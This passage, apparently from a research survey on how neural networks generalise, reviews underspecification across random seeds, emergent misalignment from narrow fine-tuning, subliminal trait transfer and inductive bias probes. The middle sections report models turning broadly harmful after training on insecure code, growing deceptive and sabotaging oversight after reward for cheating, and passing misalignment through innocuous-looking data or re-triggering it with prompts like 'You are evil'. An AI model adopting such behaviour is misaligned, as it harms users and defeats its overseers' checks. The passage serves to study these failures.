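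The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic test that includes sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that treats shared words as a sign of implication will answer that it does. On pairs of this type, the copies scored between 0% and 66.2%, with an average of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the seed made little difference on a similar type of pair with passive verbs, where no copy scored above 4%.

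*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a follow-up on these models. In it, the copies that used syntax and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins, which are regions of weights with low training loss, separated by higher loss. This makes it less likely that the copies all learned one rule with varying success.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern in a range of applications. They distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem of misleading data. With misleading data, a skin cancer classifier may rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks improve its score on the usual test, so we would expect every retrained copy to rely on them too. If the training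 procedure is underspecified, copies with equal scores have different defects.

In a simple epidemic model, different parameter values can fit the same early data. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and D the number of days that a person stays infectious. Infections initially grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.25 per day both when β = 1.25 and D = 1 and when β = 0.30 and D = 20. At the peak of the epidemic, however, about 2% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 53% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the pair of values their training procedure reached depended on its starting value of D.

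They retrained each larger system several times with small changes, usually just a new random seed. They confirmed that the copies scored similarly on the usual test, then compared them under other conditions.

| System | Copies | Usual test | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
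| BiT, a larger image model with extensive pretraining | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation between 0.3 and 0.7 |

The BERT copies came from five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tunings each. The pretraining seed also affected how strongly the copies associated occupations with gender. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities for each of the four camera types seen in training, but their reliability differed markedly on a fifth.

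Some of the variation between copies is noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on one task. The measured error rates had standard deviations of 0.80 and 2.24 percentage points. After correcting for the size of the test set, the estimated standard deviations of the true error rates were 0.21 and 2.08 points. Real differences therefore accounted for about 7% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the smaller model's scores and 86% in the larger model's. Noise of this kind can explain many small differences, but it cannot plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66.2%. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this noise when they compared ten copies of a skin-condition model. The variation for one skin type was consistent with chance, and for another it appeared to be real.

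### Claims about one model and claims about a procedure

If a behaviour depends on the seed, testing one trained model does not support a claim about the training procedure. A company that had trained only the best of the 100 BERT copies would have measured 66% accuracy on the sentences with subject and object swapped. It might have concluded that its procedure produces models that usually handle such sentences, although most models from that procedure do much worse.

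Evidence about the procedure can be equally misleading about a particular model. The average of 19% would poorly predict the score of the copy that got 66%, and anyone with that copy could test it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat a stress test as evidence about a single trained model, and say that broader comparisons require several seeds.

How many copies would be enough depends on the claim. Suppose someone trains n copies with independent seeds and all of them pass a test. With 95% confidence, the share of seeds that would lead to failure is at most

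1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is 95% for one copy, 45% for five and 3% for 100. The calculation assumes that the training data and the rest of the procedure stay the same, so it does not apply to a new version of a product trained on different data.

Repeated training can also show that a procedure is consistent. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents misgeneralised in the same way across several seeds, and all 100 BERT copies failed on passives. These results support claims about the procedure, at least for the kind of input that the researchers tested. But pretraining a very large model many times would be extremely expensive, so claims about how such models turn out in general usually rest on the assumption that the seed makes little difference to the behaviour they describe.

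### Design choices that the usual test barely registers

A deliberate change to a model can also matter much more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026) changed only the function that converts attention scores into weights. The usual choice, softmax, makes the weights on the preceding words add up to one, so more weight on one word means less on the others. The alternative, a sigmoid, sets each weight independently.

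The researchers used a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters and twelve attention units, called heads, in each layer. They compared five versions, in which the share of heads using the sigmoid ranged from none to all. For each of five seeds, the versions started with the same weights and were trained on the same web text in the same order. The researchers scored them by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

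| Text | All softmax | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back web text | 21.26 | 21.79 |
| News | 24.47 | 24.81 |
| Tweets | 133.65 | 152.92 |
| Medical papers | 64.29 | 47.24 |
| Scientific papers | 104.98 | 76.86 |

Perplexities are higher on unfamiliar text, which exaggerates the differences between them, so comparing losses is fairer. The two versions' losses differ by 0.025 per token on the held-back web text and by 0.31 on scientific papers, more than twelve times as much. On news the gap is only 0.014, so a change of source does not always reveal a large difference.

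Softmax did better on most short, informal text and the sigmoid on most long, technical text. Kang and colleagues suggest that technical documents spread the relevant information over many words, which suits independent weights. They based their ranking of the 15 kinds of text on these same results, and two kinds do not fit the pattern, so the explanation needs testing on other text. They also used only one model size and one training corpus. Perplexity shows that the versions behave differently but not which rules they learned.

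Glowacki (2026) reports a similar contrast from particle physics in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*. He trained networks to distinguish the sprays of particles left by gluons from those left by W bosons. He penalised some of the networks for changing their answer when a spray was transformed according to a symmetry of special relativity. The score was the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of sprays, one of each type, so guessing would score 0.5. On the original task, networks averaged 0.985 with the penalty and 0.988 without it. When top quarks replaced W bosons, the averages were 0.532 and 0.418. The penalty helped, but 0.532 is barely better than guessing, and the averages come from only three seeds.

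### From small experiments to large systems

Many of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch, or training data made ambiguous on purpose. Large language models are trained on far more varied data, which may rule out many shortcuts. The coin experiment supports this possibility, since a little variety in the training data had a large effect. Pretraining can also bias a model toward the intended rule, as it seems to have done for sentence structure.

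In the systems researchers checked, larger size and pretraining did not stop copies of a model from generalising differently. The BERT copies started from a pretrained model and were trained on a natural dataset, but still varied widely. The larger BERT varied more between seeds than the smaller one. The BiT image model was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on distorted pictures, but its copies still differed far more on those pictures than on ordinary ones. All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the amount they varied is not an estimate of how much current systems vary.

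The direction of a preference is even harder to generalise to other tasks or systems. The GRU with attention by position followed sentence structure on one task and ignored it on another, although both tasks used nearly the same grammar and vocabulary. The coin experiment shows that an agent can remain competent while pursuing the wrong goal, even when its training reward is exactly what the designers wanted, but it would be unreasonable to infer from this that language models prefer easy substitutes for the goals their developers intend.

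To correct such a failure with data, developers need to know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin because they had built the ambiguity themselves. A developer might want to know whether a chatbot has learned to behave well always, or only when there are signs that someone is checking. The training data would need examples without such signs, and the developer may not know what the chatbot can recognise as a sign.

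## How pretrained language models generalise from narrow fine-tuning

A pretrained language model can write like many kinds of speaker, from careful experts to villains, because its training text contains examples of all of them. Fine-tuning tends to strengthen behaviour the model can already produce before it creates new behaviour, so pretraining acts like a prior when the model learns from the fine-tuning examples.

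An idealised calculation shows the effect such a prior can have. Suppose a model's predictions are a weighted mix of the predictions of three kinds of assistant: a careful one (98.9%), a generally malicious one (1%), and one that sabotages code but is otherwise helpful (0.1%). The careful assistant answers an ordinary coding request with insecure code 5% of the time, and the other two do so 90% of the time. After three insecure answers, Bayes' rule gives the malicious assistant about 90% of the weight, the saboteur 9% and the careful assistant less than 2%. With further examples, the malicious assistant remains ten times as likely as the saboteur, because both fit the data equally well. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a security class, all three assistants would write it, and the weights would not change.

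Gradient descent does not apply Bayes' rule, but some experiments on language models have given results that look like this.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Each training response consisted only of code with a security flaw, without any comment. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before the fine-tuning, but afterwards it did so on more than 80% of held-out tasks.

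Betley and colleagues also asked eight questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and used a language model to grade the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. Some of the misaligned answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful or deceptive answers that appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

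The rate depends heavily on the model and the questions. It was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate in the original experiments was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

The coding examples fit both a narrow rule about code and a broad rule about harming users, much like the deliberately ambiguous data in the previous section. Betley and colleagues used three comparisons to find out what led models to generalise broadly. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but did not show the same broad misbehaviour, whereas the original insecure-code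 models mostly kept refusing such requests.

Other bad data can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, but not with correct advice on the same subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

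### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why such narrow training spreads. The main proposals make different predictions.

| Explanation | What fine-tuning does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared persona | Strengthens a harmful character learned in pretraining | The character is detectable before fine-tuning, and suppressing it prevents the broad change |
| Implied intent | Favours harmful aims when they best explain the examples | An innocent reason in the prompt reduces the effect |
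| Erosion | Wears away earlier safety training | Models without safety training show no such effect |
| Similarity | Changes answers to prompts that the model represents much like the training prompts | Misalignment falls with distance from the training data |
| Persona collapse | Blurs the differences between characters | Keeping the characters distinct prevents the broad change |

Some of these are compatible. For instance, the implied intent of the examples could be what strengthens a harmful persona.

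*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes the erosion account, but erosion cannot be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant, and it also gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code but not on secure code. The exact rate is hard to interpret because the model answered everything with code. The researchers had to put their questions inside a small web application, and one answer, a line of code that displayed "join my cult", could count as insecure code or as misalignment. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made this version about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

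*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a test of the collapse account. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while preserving its questionnaire answers when it plays different characters. If the assistant still shifted towards harmful characters, collapse would not be necessary for the shift.

### Evidence for a persona

Wang and colleagues looked for the persona with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity over some of its pretraining text, then compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed them.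 After reinforcement learning, some models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports an origin in pretraining, but a stronger test would be to pretrain the model again without such stories and see whether the effect shrinks.

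Nadaf extracted a persona from a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model process the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response's words were identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected the description of the speaker. He did this in four unrelated subject areas and found nearly the same few directions of activity in each.

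When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%. However, removing them also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, so the experiment did not show that a model can learn the bad task without the broad change. The model had also already been trained as an assistant, so the persona may not have come from pretraining.

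His results on implied intent are mixed. The first step of training on insecure code raised the relative probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step of training on the same code with an educational request. But after full training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained with the educational request did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o.

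### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation by similarity. They fine-tuned six open-weight models on four sets of bad examples, in twelve combinations. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity for the training prompts and for 822 test prompts, and measured how far the activity for each test prompt was from the average for the training prompts. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

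Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. However, the pattern appeared in many layers.

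The format of the training examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had found a related effect in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers more often when they asked for answers in a format closer to the code it had trained on.

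These findings count against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a persona across all prompts. Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with models that a prompt had told to be evil. Harmfulness fell with distance in the fine-tuned models (an average correlation of −0.75) but hardly at all in the prompted ones (−0.08). The four models differed widely, though. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning. The comparison is also consistent with a persona that fine-tuning strengthens mainly on prompts resembling the training data.

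Findings conflict more sharply on whether different bad datasets strengthen the same representation inside a model. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from a version of Olmo trained on insecure code and removed it from a version trained on bad medical advice. This raised the medical version's misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own direction lowered it to 1.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with a single direction behind all emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature worked across many misaligned models, but they found it in a different model with a different method.

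Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question left its meaning intact but could greatly change how harmful the answers were, and distance did not reliably predict these changes. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the harmfulness scores did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict the score of each question from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. They measured how strongly that activity pointed along 150 random directions and fitted a simple statistical model to these measurements. The statistical model explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores on questions not used to fit it. The method worked with activity from the pretrained model as well as from the assistant, which is good evidence that the prior influences where misalignment appears. But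 the bad data also matter, because different bad datasets produced different patterns of scores across questions, which would not happen if the prior determined everything.

### The search for a narrow solution

If a model can fit the bad examples without becoming broadly misaligned, training it differently might produce that result. Betley and colleagues considered stopping training early, but when they tracked an open-weight coding model, its misalignment kept rising as it got better at writing insecure code. There was no obvious point at which to stop.

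Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which set how large the training steps are at each stage. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the step size. The researchers looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but was clearly better aligned on other questions. Small sets of test answers suggested some such differences, but the largest shrank as the researchers collected more answers.

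So these schedules did not separate the narrow lesson from the broad one. A narrow solution may still exist, since the search covered only one model and one dataset and did not change the training objective. Huang and colleagues obtained their poisoned image classifiers by changing the objective. Similarly, training with an objective that penalised misaligned answers outside finance might produce a narrow solution that none of these schedules reached.

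### Response length and matched controls

Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *An Emergent Mirage* and traced it partly to the length of the answers. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The risky advice quickly misaligned the model, and about 40 safe examples realigned it. The second round of risky advice seemed to have little effect.

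The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Response length therefore explains much of the quick and apparently lasting recovery in their experiment, but not the original misalignment, which they reproduced. They did not test GPT-4o or insecure code, so Wang and colleagues' result may have a different explanation.

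In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with stricter controls. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 bad datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), discrimination and dangerous content, instead of one general score. They excluded test questions from the same subject area as the training data.

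For each behaviour they computed

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so that a shift of 1 means the worst possible rate. A rise from 60% to 77%, for example, is a shift of 0.425. The controls showed almost no shift. This supports the claim that the bad answers cause the broad change, and it is further evidence against the idea that fine-tuning of any kind simply wears away safety training.

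The effect varied greatly between models, with no clear relation to size. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its shift may reflect lost competence. Qwen's result may come from its unusual architecture, in which the fine-tuning method left many components untouched. Each combination had only one random seed, and the BERT experiments in the previous section show that results can differ considerably between seeds.

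Domingues and colleagues also put the eight original questions to every model. The answers were a good guide to how much a model had changed overall, but not to what had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on these questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. The insecure-code data, which had caused 20% misaligned answers in GPT-4o, produced an average rate of 0.00 on the original questions in these eight models, yet the same models shifted by 0.18 on discrimination.

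The 2026 studies agree that fine-tuning on narrow bad data can cause misbehaviour well outside the training topic, and that the extent of the misbehaviour depends on the model, the data and the test question. They conflict on whether good data are harmless. Domingues and colleagues' controls, which were trained on good data, barely changed, but Zhang and colleagues found that even the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions on a web forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. The two studies used different data, questions and graders, and nobody has yet identified which difference explains the conflicting results.

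### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A reader can see what is wrong with the training examples that cause emergent misalignment, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describe a case in which the examples look meaningless. They told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed incorrectly formatted outputs and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect. Cloud and colleagues call this transfer of a trait subliminal learning.

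Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. The teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. In another experiment, the student learned from the teacher's written reasoning on school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded 56% of the solutions, keeping only correct ones that showed no sign of misalignment. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

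This transfer depends on the two models starting out alike. Students did not reliably pick up a preference from a teacher built on a different base model. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other and reportedly share the same initial weights. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training it on them, had no effect. If the numbers contained a message about owls that any capable model could read, we would expect the preference to transfer in these cases too.

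Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the role of shared weights, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small step d. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the network's outputs for some input. The teacher's outputs then change by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights move by

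s = η JᵀJd,

where η is a positive step size. Therefore

d · s = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step never points against the teacher's, whatever the input. If the teacher's step reduced some loss by gradient descent, the student's step also reduces that loss or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher, it has a different J, so the last line no longer contains a square and the product can be negative.

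The theorem covers one small training step and does not give the size of the effect. In open-weight models, only some animal preferences transferred. The student and teacher may not need identical starting weights. In an experiment with small image classifiers, matching starting behaviour was enough. Developers could create such a match by first training one model to imitate another, which is common practice.

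The same numbers can affect one model and not another, so we cannot judge whether a dataset is harmless from its visible content alone. As Cloud and colleagues point out, subliminal learning also complicates the evidence on emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained GPT-4o on bad advice that GPT-4o had largely written. But subliminal learning is unlikely to explain all the results. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning supplied only a reward for each answer, and Zhang and colleagues used human-written chemistry answers specifically to avoid training on model-written text.

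### Prompts that change what a model learns

The comparison with educational requests suggests that generalisation can be controlled by giving the model an explanation for the bad examples during training, a method called inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, the models rarely showed broad misalignment under ordinary prompts. The training examples were the same as before, but the instruction already accounted for them, so fitting them required less change to the model's default behaviour.

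Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this explanation on harmless traits. In one case, the training answers were playful and brief, but the researchers wanted the model to learn only the playfulness. When they asked for brief answers during training and dropped the request afterwards, the model kept almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. Prompts that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to do more to stop the model from learning it as a default. Some prompts pushed the model in the opposite direction.

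Developers can also change the prior before fine-tuning, as *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) does by moving the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one model prepared this way had a misalignment rate of 0.17 outside the training domain and 0.21 within it, compared with 0.41 and 0.49 for a model without the preparation. In this experiment, earlier training changed how far a model generalised from bad advice, as the account of pretraining as a prior would predict.

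A model trained with inoculation still learns the unwanted behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes this behaviour as becoming conditional on the training prompt. Tan and colleagues brought the misalignment back with the prompt "You are evil", and to some degree with "You write insecure code".

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that the wording of an inoculation prompt mattered in an experiment where fine-tuning could lead models to identify as Hitler. Models trained without such a prompt gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. One training prompt reduced this to 6%. Another, which asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, reduced it to 2% and stopped the models from identifying as Hitler by default. But restoring that prompt at test time made them identify as Hitler 90% of the time, and some other test prompts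 raised the rate of misaligned answers to 13%.

A test with the default prompt would miss this behaviour, so a claim that inoculation has made a model safe depends on an assumption about which prompts it will receive in use. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to choose better test prompts. Prompts that produced internal activity closer to that of the training prompt brought back more of the suppressed behaviour, but a prompt's wording can be a poor guide to that closeness. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, "You write secure code" also brought back some of the misalignment.

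## Testing whether a pretrained model extrapolates by the right rule

A model that predicts planetary positions well may have learned Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, or Johannes Kepler's older rule that each orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. For a single planet and a much heavier sun, the two rules give the same future positions, so accurate forecasts don't show which one the model learned. The model could also be using something quite unlike either rule.

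In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed a test called an inductive bias probe. They give a pretrained model a little data from new tasks and study how it extrapolates. The probe tests whether the model's inductive bias favours a particular kind of function, whereas Boopathy and colleagues' figure in bits measured how much inductive bias a task requires.

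### How the probe works

The probe starts from a candidate world model, which is a set of states and a rule that assigns a state to every input. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, an agent moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The input is its list of moves (left, right or stay), and the state is the position it has reached. The inputs "right" and "right, right, left" have the same state, position 2.

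The researchers then invent tasks that depend only on the state. For each task, they flip a coin to give every position the label 0 or 1, and they label 100 move lists according to where each one ends. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples and record its predictions for other move lists. After doing this for 100 such datasets, they compare the predictions for pairs of inputs and compute two scores:

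R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

R-IB measures a model's inductive bias towards making matching predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures its bias towards making different predictions for inputs with different states. Both are necessary, because a model that gives every input the same label has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Since the labels are coin flips, even a perfect learner makes matching predictions for about half of the pairs with different states, but Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that a perfect learner gets 1 and an uninformative one gets 0.

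When the states are continuous quantities, the researchers compare the model with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. If the oracle makes similar predictions for two inputs across the datasets, the model should too.

### Orbits without Newton's law

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to continue them. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a word. On new solar systems, the model's squared error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which nothing moves.

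The Newtonian state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 small tasks in which the output was a linear function of this state. The resulting models often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar states.

They also tested the law of gravitation directly. The force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

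F = G m₁m₂ / r².

After fine-tuning on the correct force vectors for 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, the model predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A simple method that received the true state and copied the forces from the most similar labelled points did well with the same amount of data.

Next they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force across about 10,000 solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the simple method's predictions all five times.

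Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This slightly overstates the result, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned model. The five formulas all approximate a single function, and when no simple formula fits, a search can easily return a different formula for each sample. The results do show that the function was not Newton's law.

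Another difficulty is that the simple method was given the planet's mass, m₁. This cannot be inferred from the positions, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. When testing force vectors, they rescaled the forces within each system, which removes the masses. When testing force strengths, they included two correct values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also pretrained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did just as badly.

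### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

The researchers ran the probe on the line of five positions and on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. In Othello, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the board. They tested five architectures, three of which appear below. The "untrained" models were fine-tuned from random weights, without pretraining.

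| Model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

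All the pretrained models had passed the usual test, which checks whether a model's top prediction is a legal move. The top prediction was legal every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The result on the line means little, because "stay" is always legal there. The probe scores were high for very short lines and fell as Vafa and colleagues added positions.

In every architecture, the predictions distinguished less well between states with the same legal moves than between states with different ones. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line, for example, allow the same three moves, and many different Othello boards have the same legal moves. For the pretrained transformer in Othello, D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong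 board that still had the correct set of legal moves. Pretraining on next moves seems to have biased the models towards the distinctions that matter for the next move.

### What a low score means

A model with a low score can still have learned something useful about the state from pretraining. In Othello, pretraining hardly changed the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to report which colour had more pieces on the board, it was right 95.6% of the time with pretraining and 75.4% without.

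D-IB may be too demanding here. The coin flips give unrelated labels to boards that differ by one piece, so a learner biased towards giving similar boards similar labels scores lower, even though that bias helps when the task is to count pieces.

Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores also did better on three tasks of this kind. They combine the two scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and give the correlations with accuracy, without signs, as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. Recalculating the correlations from their published scores gives almost exactly the same sizes, but all three are negative, meaning that models with better probe scores tended to be less accurate. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of the largest correlation. The published results therefore give no reason to use the probe to predict how well a model will do on new tasks.

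### Could the adaptation be at fault?

The probe tests a pretrained model together with a method of adapting it, and the fine-tuning might fail to use the right information even if the model contains it. Vafa and colleagues varied some of the fine-tuning settings. Fine-tuning the Othello transformer for 500 steps instead of 10 changed its scores only slightly. Using 500 examples instead of 10 raised D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85 but lowered R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58, so no setting gave high values for both.

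The study also tested three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) without fine-tuning. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the correct force strengths for ten of them, and asked for the rest. Most predictions were poor, and a search for a formula that fit them did not recover Newton's law. This makes it harder to blame such failures on fine-tuning alone. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompts did not mention that the numbers were forces, so it doesn't rule out that these models could apply Newton's law when asked to.

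The format of the data can also determine which rule a pretrained model follows. Aguilar and colleagues gave points from a sine curve to TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of numbers. With the same weights, its error outside the range of those points was 226.2% when the input was x and 0.1% when the inputs were sin x and cos x. The second format supplies the assumption that the curve repeats, so part of the improvement comes from the user's choice of inputs.

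When Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, values of a polynomial that approximates a sine near zero, it continued them as a sine. Its error was 9.5% measured against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that had produced the data. Pretraining had in effect made the model favour the sine, although the data could barely distinguish the two functions. The two-function bound describes this situation.

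Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit result to choices made before pretraining. The 7,000 bins start with unrelated random codes, so the model has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that, in the model Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear readout of a bin's position from its code explained only 86% of the variation. A model that encodes position this imprecisely would be poor at computing distances, and the law of gravitation depends on distance.

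They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions, which kept small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a(t) is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Two positions are therefore enough if the model can work out the force. With a long record, it can fit an ellipse instead.

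| Past positions available | Variation in force explained | Variation in ellipse parameters explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

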